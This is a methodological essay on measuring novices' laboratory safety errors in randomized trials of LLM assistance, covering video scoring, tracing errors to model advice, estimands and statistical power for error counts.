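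The general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did poorly on this test, scoring only about 2 out of 5 for identifying errors. Both are now well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Cong and colleagues also trained their own model on laboratory video and report that its largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy on footage held back from training.

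This result is promising, but it doesn't show that the system can measure safety. Cong and colleagues don't break it down by type of error, so the accuracy on sterile breaches could be much higher or lower than 90%. Sterile technique also mainly protects the sample, and their other examples, such as wrong incubation times and badly prepared reactions, can ruin an experiment without endangering anyone. They report no separate result for touching the face, touching phones with dirty gloves or spilling material outside a cabinet.

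Accuracy is also a misleading measure when errors are rare. In 1,000 steps with 20 errors, software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Software that caught 90% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct steps would produce 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. A human would then have to check 116 steps instead of 1,000.

Glasses give a good view of the hands, but they point away from the wearer's face, so they would often miss a touch to the chin or nose. A fixed camera would help with this. LabOS also analyses only four frames a second, so a quick touch may appear in just two or three frames, and a higher frame rate would help. The live warnings that make LabOS useful to a researcher would have to be turned off in a trial, because otherwise the measuring equipment would itself become a form of AI assistance.

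Other systems have similar limits. In *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice*, Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025) tested an AI agent on proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. They found that it could identify common mistakes, but its spatial recognition needed improvement. This is a serious weakness for safety scoring, because the same act can be harmless inside a cabinet and risky ten centimetres in front of it. *BioMARS* (2025) describes automated error detection for a laboratory robot, which does not cover human errors such as touching one's face.

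*Beyond the Desk* (2026) deals with safety more directly. In it, scientists described how they would like AI to help in the laboratory. One imagined a system that would notice an open incubator door in an empty room and alert someone working elsewhere. A door left open for several minutes is probably much easier for software to detect than a glove that brushes a nose for half a second.

In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,207 images showing 362 laboratory scenarios. They used AI to generate the images from written descriptions because real hazards are unsafe to stage. These images can test whether a model recognises a hazard that is visible at a single moment, but not whether it can detect one that depends on earlier events, such as someone holding a phone in a glove that touched a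 culture flask two minutes before.

An uplift trial with harmless cells could supply the missing footage, since its participants would make real handling errors that are safe to film. Human raters would still need to score a random sample of the footage from each arm. Organisers could then run the software on the same sample to find out which errors it misses and whether it misses more in one room than in the other.

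## Tracing safety errors to the AI's advice

Suppose raters score the video from both arms and find that participants with a model opened flasks on the bench twice as often as those without one. Random assignment provides good evidence that access to the model caused the difference, but it doesn't explain how. Participants may have read in the model's answers that the bench was fine, or followed instructions that left out the cabinet. The explanation matters because a developer can correct wrong answers, but better answers won't help participants who don't read them.

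### Routes from a model to an error

| Route | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | The model says it is safe to open a flask on a bench wiped with alcohol, and the participant does so. | An answer that contradicts the scoring sheet, followed by the act it recommended |
| Missing precaution | The model explains how to spin cells but leaves out sealed cups, and the participant carries a loose tube. | An answer that covers the operation without the precaution, and fewer such errors among people whose answers included it |
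| Correct advice not followed | The model warns her to cover her phone, and she leaves it uncovered. | A clear warning on her screen before the error |
| Question never asked | She never mentions that she uses her phone with gloves on. | No message about the hazard, and a suitable warning when someone later describes the situation to the same model |
| Riskier step reached sooner | Good advice gets her to a messier task in week four instead of week six. | Similar error rates in both arms at the same step, but more time at risky steps in the LLM arm |

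Wrong advice is hard for a beginner to spot. Joe Torres, one of the Active Site researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Bad safety advice is even harder to notice, because following it may not spoil the experiment.

A model that can state the right precaution when asked may still leave it out if the user doesn't ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices using LLMs scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the models, but it suggests that users miss much of the information a model could give them. Tests that put laboratory-safety questions straight to a model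 can't detect this problem, because they score the model's answers and not what users do.

Some evidence already suggests that models get people to later steps sooner. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the LLM arm completed the step. People in that arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so those who progressed faster could start a different kind of work earlier.

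Spending more time on error-prone steps can raise the number of errors without making anyone less careful. Suppose that people in both arms make 1 error an hour in cell culture and 3 an hour in virus production, and that everyone works for 20 hours. Someone in the internet arm who spends 18 hours on cell culture and 2 on virus production will make 24 errors. Someone in the LLM arm who spends 14 hours on cell culture and 6 on virus production will make 32. The organisers could not trace the extra eight errors to any message in the chat log. They would have to compare the two arms' error rates at each step.

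### What the Active Site transcripts revealed

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, traced some of the trial's failed experiments by reconstructing participants' timelines and analysing their conversations with the models. They wanted to find out why the LLM arm did no better overall. They began with a part of the cloning task that needs only a computer. Participants had to work out which of 17 listed DNA fragments would join to make each plasmid, and by what method.

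The original analysis underestimated how often people in the LLM arm succeeded at the bench. Of the 77 people in that arm, 60 requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones, and 12 made the correct plasmids, which gave a bench success rate of 12 out of 56, or 21%. But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments as well, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong fragments and another 4 had used the right fragments with the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%.

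The 41% may be too high an estimate for the whole group, because the people who chose the wrong fragments might also have been worse at bench work. Someone could also use the wrong fragment because a model recommended it or because they misread a correct answer, so counts of what participants did don't measure how often the models were wrong. In the conversations, the mid-2025 models did sometimes make mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also performed much worse with poor prompts.

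The fragment analysis itself covers only advice that bears on success. Choosing the wrong DNA wastes time but exposes nobody to anything.

The method is still useful for studying safety. Checking what people used, instead of what they requested, moved 23 people from the "correct" group to the "incorrect" one. Similarly, a participant might request eye protection and leave it in the box. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the fragment step partly because the notebooks made its outcome easy to verify. To check for handling errors, researchers would need video instead, which Hong and colleagues don't mention in their account of data collection.

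### Matching the chat log to the video

Organisers first need to be able to match the times in the video to those in the chat logs. At the start of each session, they can film a screen showing the server's time. Raters then mark the errors on the video without seeing the conversations, so that a bad answer from the AI doesn't lead them to look harder for an error.

For each error, a different coder searches backwards for the AI's most recent advice about the same operation or hazard. The search should include earlier sessions, because participants remember advice and copy it into their notebooks. The coder records how old the advice was, since advice from a minute earlier is usually stronger evidence of a connection than advice from last week. The coder then compares the advice with the scoring sheet and marks it as correct, wrong or missing a precaution. If there was no relevant advice,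 the coder records that.

Suppose that, in the invented session with the hamster cells, the participant's safety training covered handwashing but not phones or the cabinet's front grille, and that her chat log contains the following:

| Minute | Error | Last relevant advice | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Leaves her notebook on the front grille | That morning, the model explained how to set up the cabinet but didn't mention the grille. | Missing precaution |
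| 12 | Forces the last drop out of the pipette | Two minutes earlier, the model told her to blow out the last drop to get the full volume. | Wrong advice followed |
| 27 | Scrolls an uncovered phone with a used glove | None. She never asked about phones. | Question never asked |
| 33 | Carries a loosely capped tube and drops it | The day before, the model told her to load tubes into sealed cups inside the cabinet. | Correct advice not followed |
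| 48 | Leaves without washing her hands | None, but her training covered it. | Probably unrelated to the model |

The advice at minute 12 is wrong only on safety grounds. Blowing out the last drop can make the volume more accurate, so a coder who judged advice by its effect on the experiment might mark this advice as correct. Coders therefore need to judge advice against the safety sheet.

At minute 27 she touched the phone to read the model's answer, so using the model was part of the hazard. People in the internet arm also have to touch a device to look things up. Organisers should compare how often people in each arm touch a device during bench work before attributing such errors to the chatbot.

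It is also unclear why she did not follow the advice about sealed cups. She may have forgotten it, skipped that paragraph or decided that the precaution was unnecessary for harmless cells. A short interview could help, but asking about the tube that afternoon would draw her attention to the mistake and might change how she works the next day. Organisers could interview a few randomly chosen participants during the trial and the rest at the end, when their memories will be worse but the questions can no longer affect the results.

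### Why coders also need sessions without errors

Coders who look only at the advice that came before errors can easily blame the wrong thing. Suppose participants make 200 trips to the centrifuge, 150 after a model's answer that left out sealed cups and 50 after an answer that included them. They make 40 errors with loose tubes, 30 after the first kind of answer and 10 after the second. The error rate is 20% in both cases, so leaving out the precaution made no visible difference, even though most of the errors followed answers that left it out.

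Coders therefore also need to trace the advice that preceded a random sample of error-free operations. This adds to the work of reading transcripts that are already long. An organiser of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), asks how researchers can go through hundreds of pages of material. The 77 people in the LLM arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which over about 37 sessions would come to about 65,000 prompts.

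Starting from the video greatly reduces the work. If coders trace 300 errors and 300 error-free operations at ten minutes each, they need 100 hours, or 200 if two people code everything independently. Software could find earlier messages that mention a centrifuge or a phone, but someone should check a sample by hand because participants often describe equipment without using its proper name.

### Coding web pages and videos the same way

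For each error in either arm, coders should look for the last relevant advice the participant got from any source. People in the internet arm also get bad advice, so if coders traced errors only to chatbots, the model would appear responsible for mistakes that a search engine would have caused just as often. People in the LLM arm could also use the web, so an error there may have come from a video rather than the model.

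When coding a video, coders should note what the demonstrator does as well as what the narrator says, because viewers may copy actions that nobody mentions. For example, the person in a YouTube video may open a flask on an ordinary bench while the narrator talks about something else. Organisers should also save copies of pages and videos during the trial, because websites change.

It is harder to know what a participant read, because she may never have reached a warning near the bottom of a long web page. If coders treat the whole page as advice, participants in the internet arm will seem to have ignored many more warnings than those in the LLM arm, where answers are usually shorter. Hong and colleagues tracked how long each window was active, but that doesn't show which paragraph was visible. With screen recordings, coders could count only the text that appeared on the screen, and apply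 the same rule to chatbot answers too long to fit on it.

The people who judge the advice may be biased for or against chatbots. One coder could rewrite each instruction as a plain sentence, such as "open the flask inside the cabinet", and another could judge it without knowing where it came from. The first coder can do the same for video demonstrations.

### Effects that no single answer explains

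Advice about one thing can change how a person does something else. Surgical researchers found signs of this by scoring many things besides the outcome they were trying to improve.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to an AI tutor, a remote human instructor or no feedback. The students removed simulated brain tumours, holding a suction tool in their dominant hand and forceps in the other. After each practice operation, the AI tutor, which was not a chatbot, classified their performance on four measures and played video feedback on any measure where they were still at novice level. It began with bleeding and the force applied with the forceps, which concern safety, and then covered how the students moved their instruments.

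By the fifth practice operation, the AI group averaged 0.14 on an automated expertise scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.62 for the group with a human instructor and −0.56 for the group without feedback. Experts who didn't know which group each student was in also rated videos of a final, more realistic operation. Their overall ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the experts rated both groups with feedback higher on respecting tissue than the group without it. Bleeding did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the AI tutor's lessons had covered it. Judged by the expertise score alone, the AI group would have looked safer than the other measures justified.

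The researchers later looked for effects on skills that the tutor had not taught. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data from the 46 students who had received either AI feedback or none, and compared them with 14 neurosurgeons. This was a cohort study of earlier data, although the two student groups had been randomly assigned in the original trial.

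The researchers compared each student's first and fifth operations on 180 measures. Outside the four that the tutor taught, 52 measures changed significantly in the AI group but not in the group without feedback. By the end, the AI group damaged less healthy tissue than the other group and reached the neurosurgeons' level. The tutor had taught the AI group to control the acceleration of their non-dominant hands, but they also moved their dominant hands more slowly and removed less tumour in a given time. Both changes took them further from the neurosurgeons' performance.

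The researchers did not correct for testing so many measures. At the usual 5% threshold, 180 tests would produce about nine significant changes by chance if nothing had changed, so some of the 52 are probably spurious. A change that is significant in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ. The findings on tissue damage and speed are stronger, because the researchers compared the two groups directly and found clear differences.

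A model that keeps stressing sterility might make a participant concentrate so hard on the flask that she forgets her gloves. A coder who searched her chat log for advice about gloves would find none and might conclude that the model had nothing to do with the error. Organisers should therefore also compare the arms on errors with no relevant advice. If these are more common in the LLM arm at the same step, the model may be affecting behaviour in ways that coders miss.

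The surgical results don't show whether a chatbot's side effects would be helpful or harmful. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers the 2022 trial and two other randomised trials, with 281 participants in total. In one of the other two, Sun and colleagues tested a different AI tutor on 124 students and found no significant difference from a human tutor. The tutor in the 2022 trial also had exact measurements of the students' movements from the simulator, whereas a chatbot usually has only what the user types or photographs.

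### Where tracing can mislead

A participant may follow correct advice and still make an error. If the model tells her to release the liquid gently and her thumb slips, the video will look much the same as if she had ignored the advice. To distinguish the two, organisers could ask her to repeat the operation with coloured water at the end of the trial. If she still spatters it while trying to be gentle, she probably lacked the skill, and a clearer warning would not have helped.

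It is hard to estimate the effect of advice by comparing heavy users of the model with light users, even with a lot of data, because people choose how much to use it. In the Active Site trial, heavy users may have been more diligent or more confused than light users. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between usage and success in cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). The interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a moderate disadvantage.

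A safety error can itself lead someone to use the model more. A participant who spills culture may send ten messages about cleaning it up, and if researchers count those messages, heavier use of the model will seem to go with accidents. Researchers should count only messages sent before the error, though even then, people who are struggling may both ask more questions and make more mistakes.

Participants' trust in the models may also change during a trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the Active Site LLM arm became less convinced that the models were helping them. They may have followed the same advice more readily early on than later, so coders should compare advice given at similar points.

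Organisers could avoid some of these problems by randomising the advice. They could split the LLM arm in two and, for one half only, instruct the model to include the relevant safety precautions whenever it gives instructions for bench work. If that half made fewer errors, missing precautions would be a likely cause of errors in the other half, regardless of who used the model most. They should randomise participants rather than sessions, because people remember warnings from one day to the next. With 77 people in the arm, each half would have only 38 or 39, so the comparison would work best for common errors such as touching a phone with used gloves. Organisers could not test the effect of wrong advice in the same way without deliberately giving people dangerous instructions.

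## Comparing error rates between the arms

Tracing errors to advice can explain how particular mistakes happened. To find out whether a model makes people safer overall, organisers have to start by comparing all errors in each arm, whatever caused them. Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*, explain the same distinction in medicine. An adverse event is anything untoward that happens to a participant, while an adverse reaction is an event that researchers attribute to the treatment.

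### Errors per person and errors per hour

In a hypothetical trial the size of Active Site's, raters record 120 errors in the LLM arm and 90 in the internet arm. People in the LLM arm also spend more time handling material.

| | LLM arm | Internet arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77 | 76 | |
| Errors | 120 | 90 | |
| Hours of handling | 600 | 400 | |
| Hours per person | 7.8 | 5.3 | 1.48 |
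| Errors per person | 1.56 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| Errors per hour | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.89 |

The average person with a model worked 48% more hours than the average person without one, and so made 32% more errors despite an 11% lower error rate per hour (1.48 × 0.89 ≈ 1.32).

A college deciding whether to give beginners access to a model should look at errors per person, which include the effect of any extra work the model encourages. A developer who wants to know whether the model's advice makes people handle material more carefully should look at errors per hour. A laboratory manager who needs a fixed number of finished cultures might prefer errors per success. If 53 people in the LLM arm and 42 in the internet arm finished, as in Active Site's cell-culture task, the rates would be 2.3 and 2.1 errors per success.

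In the real trial, either arm could have had more handling time. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, more people completed the step in the LLM arm than in the internet arm, which suggests that the LLM arm had more handling time. But the median number of attempts at cell culture was 3 in the LLM arm and 4 in the internet arm, which suggests that the LLM arm had less.

Organisers could estimate handling time without timing every participant. Daily records like Active Site's workload questionnaires would show how many days each person spent on each task. Raters could then use sampled video to measure the average handling time in a day spent on each task. They should do this separately for each arm, because people with a model may spend more of the day reading.

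Some tasks also produce more errors per hour than others. In the earlier example, the LLM arm averaged 1.6 errors an hour and the internet arm 1.2, only because people with a model spent a larger share of their time on virus production. Organisers can correct for this by applying each arm's rates to the same mix of hours. Both arms made 1 error an hour in cell culture and 3 in virus production, so with 16 hours of cell culture and 4 of virus production, each arm would make 28 errors.

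### Errors among people who got further

This correction works only if the participants who attempt virus production are comparable between the arms, and in the Active Site trial they may not have been. Participants could attempt virus production only after passing cell culture, so if the model helped weaker participants pass, more of them would have gone on to virus production in the AI arm.

Suppose that 42 people in each arm would pass cell culture with or without a model, and another 11 would pass only with one, so that 53 people in the LLM arm and 42 in the internet arm go on to virus production. There, the 42 each make 2 errors an hour and the extra 11 each make 4. If everyone works for the same time, the LLM arm averages (42 × 2 + 11 × 4) / 53 ≈ 2.4 errors an hour, and the internet arm averages 2. The LLM arm's error rate is about 20% higher, even though the model didn't change how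 anyone handled material.

Random assignment makes the 77 people in one arm comparable with the 76 in the other, but it does not ensure that the 53 and 42 who passed cell culture are comparable. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these entry requirements and participants' freedom to choose tasks make it hard to isolate the model's effect on individual tasks.

Comparing only people who attended regularly causes a similar problem. In the Active Site trial, 13 people in the LLM arm and 12 in the internet arm left early or missed too many sessions to count as regular attenders. If someone quit after splashing culture in her eye, this comparison would leave out one of the most important events in the trial.

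Comparing how bad the spills were among people who spilled something can also be misleading. Suppose the internet arm has 30 small spills and 10 large ones, and the LLM arm has 10 small and 8 large. Large spills make up 25% of the total in the internet arm and 44% in the LLM arm, although the LLM arm has fewer of both kinds. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international body that sets standards for drug trials, discusses a similar difficulty with the severity of infections after vaccination. People who become infected despite a vaccine may differ from those who become infected without it.

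The safest approach is to count errors across all tasks for everyone in each arm, recording zero virus-production errors for people who never reached that stage. To compare how carefully people do the later work, organisers could end the trial by giving everyone the same exercise for the same length of time. Staff would grow the cells for it, so people who failed cell culture could also take part.

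### Defining the comparison in advance

Before the trial, organisers can avoid many of these problems by defining an estimand, which is a precise description of the effect they want to estimate. According to ICH, an estimand specifies the treatments, the population, what to measure for each person and how to summarise the difference between the groups. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Hong and colleagues defined their completion outcomes this way. ICH's framework also covers safety outcomes and events that can happen to the same person more than once.

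A safety officer's intervention is one such event. ICH describes five strategies, which could apply to it as follows:

| Strategy | What organisers would do | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Count the errors and spills that happened, regardless of interventions | The model's effect in a supervised laboratory |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what would have happened if no officer had been there | The model's effect without supervision |
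| Composite | Count an intervention as a bad outcome in itself | How often people either caused a spill or had to be stopped |
| While on treatment | Count errors only up to the first intervention | How people worked before an officer corrected them |
| Principal stratum | Compare only people who would never need stopping in either arm | The effect on unusually careful people, whom organisers could not reliably identify |

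The composite strategy suits the count of serious events, because an alert officer doesn't lower an arm's count. Organisers could use the treatment policy strategy for errors after an intervention and keep counting them, since a warning is part of working in a supervised laboratory.

People outside the trial will probably care most about unsupervised work, but the hypothetical strategy depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose the LLM arm has 12 spills and 10 interventions, and the internet arm has 8 spills and 20 interventions. If a share *s* of the stopped acts would have ended in spills, the totals without officers would be 12 + 10*s* and 8 + 20*s*. The LLM arm has the higher total if *s* is below 40% and the lower total if *s* is above 40%. Organisers could estimate *s* from video of similar acts that no officer stopped in time.

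Organisers also need a rule for participants who drop out. ICH distinguishes stopping a treatment from leaving a study. A participant who stops using the model but keeps coming to the laboratory should stay in the LLM arm, and raters should continue to count her errors. If a participant leaves the study, he provides no more data. For errors per person, it may be reasonable to count no errors after he leaves, because a beginner who gave up at home would also stop having laboratory accidents. But if organisers want to know how many errors people would make in eight full weeks of work, his remaining weeks are missing data that they have to estimate. In either case, they should record why he left.

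ICH also advises defining the effect so that it doesn't reflect differences in how long researchers observed people. This is good advice when the length of observation doesn't depend on the treatment. In an uplift trial, though, a model may lead someone to spend longer at the bench, and dividing errors by hours removes that part of its effect. Errors per person should therefore be the main comparison, with errors per hour to help explain it.

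For example, the main estimand might be the number of exposure-prone acts per person in the LLM arm divided by the number per person in the internet arm. It would cover everyone in both arms over 39 supervised sessions and include acts that an officer interrupted after they began.

### How many errors a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For error counts, power depends mainly on the number of errors. The simplest model is a Poisson distribution, which assumes that errors occur independently and that everyone in an arm has the same underlying rate. The standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is then about √(1/E₁ + 1/E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the numbers of errors in the two arms.

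For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the logarithm of the true ratio has to be about 2.8 times this uncertainty. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so

1/E₁ + 1/E₂ = (0.405 / 2.8)² ≈ 0.021

If the arms have equal handling time and one has 1.5 times as many errors as the other, detecting the difference requires about 200 errors in total, with 120 in one arm and 80 in the other. Detecting a smaller difference requires many more.

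| True rate ratio | Errors needed in both arms together |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | About 640 |
| 1.5 | About 200 |
| 2 | About 75 |
| 3 | About 35 |

Common errors would reach these numbers quickly. At 2.6 face touches an hour, the rate in the study of BSL-2 workers, raters would find 200 in about 77 hours of video. Spills are much harder to study, because the 45 or so in the earlier example would give only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a ratio of 1.5.

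Completion was also a statistically weak outcome. After the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Comparing common errors could therefore be more informative than comparing completion, which the trial was designed to do.

Romero-Severson and colleagues question whether uplift studies should aim for statistical power. After trying their protocol on volunteers, they concluded that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for these studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how an AI system changes what people do. They argue that regulators and designers aren't currently making a yes-or-no decision that needs one unambiguous answer.

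This is sensible advice for a trial with ten people. In a larger trial, a detailed description can still mislead if the pattern it describes arose by chance. Organisers could publish the rate ratio, with a range of uncertainty, alongside the detailed account, without reducing either to "uplift" or "no uplift".

### When a few people make most of the errors

The figure of 200 errors is too low if some people are much more error-prone than others. In the invented trial with 120 and 90 errors, one man might have made 40 of the LLM arm's 120 errors because he kept touching his phone with used gloves. Without him, the LLM arm would average 1.05 errors per person, below the internet arm's 1.18, so his habit alone would have changed which arm looked safer.

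Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. A negative binomial model allows for it by letting the underlying rate differ from person to person. If people make μ errors on average, the variance is μ + φμ², where φ measures how much their rates differ. When φ is 0, this is a Poisson model. When φ is 1, the standard deviation of people's underlying rates equals the average rate.

With *n* people in each arm, the sum that had to be about 0.021 becomes 1/E₁ + 1/E₂ + 2φ/*n*. Watching more video increases the number of errors and so reduces the first two terms, but only recruiting more people reduces the last. With about 76 people in each arm and a true ratio of 1.5, the requirements are:

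| φ | Errors needed in both arms together |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 200 |
| 0.2 | About 265 |
| 0.4 | About 400 |
| 0.6 | About 800 |
| Above 0.8 | No number is enough |

The face-touching study suggests that this is a real danger. The 93 workers touched their faces an average of 4.3 times each. If they had all shared the same rate and been observed for the same time, only about one would have had no touches, but 26 had none. A negative binomial distribution with that many zeros would have a φ of about 1.6. Some of the variation may have come from unequal observation times or differences between laboratories. But if φ were 1.6 in an uplift trial, organisers would need more than 150 people in each arm to detect a ratio of 1.5, however much video they reviewed.

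Researchers could film every participant doing the same short exercise before anyone learns which arm they are in. Adjusting for each person's errors in that exercise would remove some of the variation between people, but not the effect of sharing a room.

*Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026) explains that researchers need estimates of the control group's event rate and the amount of overdispersion to calculate the size of such a trial. No wet-lab uplift trial has published either estimate for safety errors, so organisers would have to get them from a pilot. They should also report what they find. According to *Systematic review of analytical methods applied to longitudinal studies of malaria*, most of the reviewed studies that assumed a Poisson distribution did not state whether the researchers had checked for overdispersion.

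Novices' error rates may also fall as they gain experience, but negative binomial regression assumes constant rates. *Sample size calculation for the Andersen-Gill model comparing rates of recurrent events* (2020) provides a sample size method for trials in which rates change over time. The Andersen-Gill model still estimates one overall rate ratio, so organisers should also plot errors by week in case the AI prevents many errors in the first week and hardly any by the eighth.

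### What zero serious events can rule out

Even if none of the 77 people in the LLM arm has a confirmed exposure, the trial is too small to rule out a substantial risk. If each person has a probability *p* of at least one exposure during the trial, the chance that all 77 avoid it is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.8%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, about 19 people in a class of 500 beginners would have at least one exposure.

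A trial would need 299 people in the arm, still with no exposures, to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. These limits apply only to people working under the same conditions for the same length of time, so they could be too low for people working without safety officers.

Finding no events in either arm also provides very little information about the difference in risk between them. If the true risk were 1% per person in the LLM arm and 0.1% in the internet arm, a trial with 77 and 76 people would still have no events in either arm about 43% of the time. Even if serious events did occur, a difference that looks clear might not be statistically significant. In arms of this size, five exposures in one arm and none in the other would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, while six and none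 would meet it.

### Why a one-sided test does not suit harms

Hong and colleagues tested only whether the LLM arm did better than the internet arm. A one-sided test needs less data than a two-sided test to detect an improvement, but it can't provide evidence of a decline. It was a reasonable choice for studying misuse, because a model would be restricted for making novices better at growing viruses, not worse.

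For safety errors, a change in either direction matters. Suppose the arms have equal handling time, and raters record 120 errors in the LLM arm and 80 in the control arm. If the counts are Poisson, a one-sided test for fewer errors in the LLM arm gives P ≈ 0.998, which readers might take to mean that the model had no effect. A two-sided test gives P ≈ 0.005, which is strong evidence of a difference. Testing only for an increase could miss a model that prevents accidents.

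The word "uplift" may encourage people to look only for improvements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

A two-sided test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that a model is safe, because the trial may have had too few errors to detect one. Organisers who want to show that a model does little harm should choose a margin beforehand. They might decide, for example, that the error rate with a model should be no more than 25% higher than without one. The model would meet this standard only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio was below 1.25. This one-sided test for harm is called a non-inferiority comparison, and it doesn't count a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

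In the invented trial with 120 errors in 600 hours and 90 in 400, the ratio per hour is 0.89, with an interval of 0.68 to 1.17 if the counts are Poisson. The LLM arm would meet the standard. If clustering doubled the variance, the interval would be 0.60 to 1.31, and the arm would fail. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) gives formulas that allow for overdispersion and unequal follow-up times. Even without overdispersion, a trial with a margin of 1.25 would need about 630 errors for 80% power if the model truly had no effect.

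ICH warns that groups in a non-inferiority trial can look more alike when people stop their assigned treatment or use another one. In the Active Site trial, some people in the LLM arm barely used the models, and four in the internet arm admitted using AI. Both would tend to move a rate ratio towards 1 and make a harmful model look acceptable. Organisers should therefore also estimate the effect of actually using the model, though people who use it heavily may differ from those who don't.

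### Safe completion in the cell-culture task

Counting only safe completions could change the difference between the arms. In the cell-culture task of the Active Site trial, 53 of 77 people in the LLM arm and 42 of 76 in the internet arm finished, a difference of 13.6 percentage points. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the people who finished in the LLM arm and 10 of those who finished in the internet arm made an error above the severity limit. Then 33 of 77 and 32 of 76 would have finished safely, a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

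| | LLM arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 33 (42.9%) | 32 (42.1%) |
| Finished unsafely | 20 (26.0%) | 10 (13.2%) |
| Did not finish | 24 (31.2%) | 34 (44.7%) |

The apparent uplift almost disappears when only safe completions are counted, because the arms then differ by less than one percentage point. The proportion of people who finished unsafely doubles with a model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in safe completion runs from about 15 points worse with a model to 16 points better, so the model may still have had a benefit.

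The higher rate of serious errors among finishers in the LLM arm doesn't by itself show that the model made people careless, because it leaves out the errors of those who didn't finish. Suppose that 6 of the 24 non-finishers in the LLM arm and 16 of the 34 in the internet arm also made serious errors. Each arm would then have 26 people with a serious error, or about 34% of its members. In that case, the model might simply have helped some error-prone people finish who would otherwise have made the same errors and failed.

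Very different results can also produce the same combined score. If 90% of people finish and half of those who finish work unsafely, safe completion is 45%. It is also 45% if only 45% finish and all of them work safely. A company choosing a training tool might accept either result, but a biosafety officer would strongly prefer the one in which nobody finishes unsafely.

The score also depends on which attempts count. Participants in the Active Site trial could repeat a task as often as they liked. If organisers looked only at the successful attempt, they would ignore a spill during an earlier one, even though it was just as dangerous. If they looked at every attempt, people who needed more tries would have more chances to fail the safety standard. If each attempt had a 10% chance of a serious error, 73% of people would get through three attempts without a serious error, but only 66% would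 get through four. Counting every attempt makes more sense, because each extra attempt is another chance for an accident.

Organisers should therefore publish completion and safety separately as well as together. A four-row table could show how many people in each arm finished with a serious error, finished without one, failed to finish with one, and failed to finish without one. Organisers should also name both outcomes when they register the trial, so that they can't later choose whichever makes the model look better or worse. Surgical researchers often fail to do this. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery adequately defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms in advance.

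## What recorded errors say about accident risk

Suppose a trial finds that beginners who use an AI model commit 25% more exposure-prone acts per person than beginners who don't. A biosafety officer would want to know how many extra infections to expect in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. A trial with harmless cells can't measure that directly, so the officer would have to estimate it in several steps.

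### From acts to infections

The usual way to do this is to multiply four terms:

expected infections = number of acts × chance of an error per act × chance of exposure per error × chance of infection per exposure

An act here is a single operation, such as moving liquid from one tube to another.

| Term | Can a trial estimate it? | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Number of acts | Yes, from sampled video | Records of how much work a laboratory does |
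| Error per act | Yes, for trained and supervised beginners | Error studies in working laboratories |
| Exposure per error | Partly, with tracers on gloves and skin | Measurements of what spills release |
| Infection per exposure | No | Infection records and research on infectious doses |

In an example with invented numbers, 100 beginners each perform 1,000 acts. They make an error in 0.5% of acts, 2% of errors expose someone, and 1% of exposures cause an infection. The expected number of infections is 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1, or one infection for every ten such groups.

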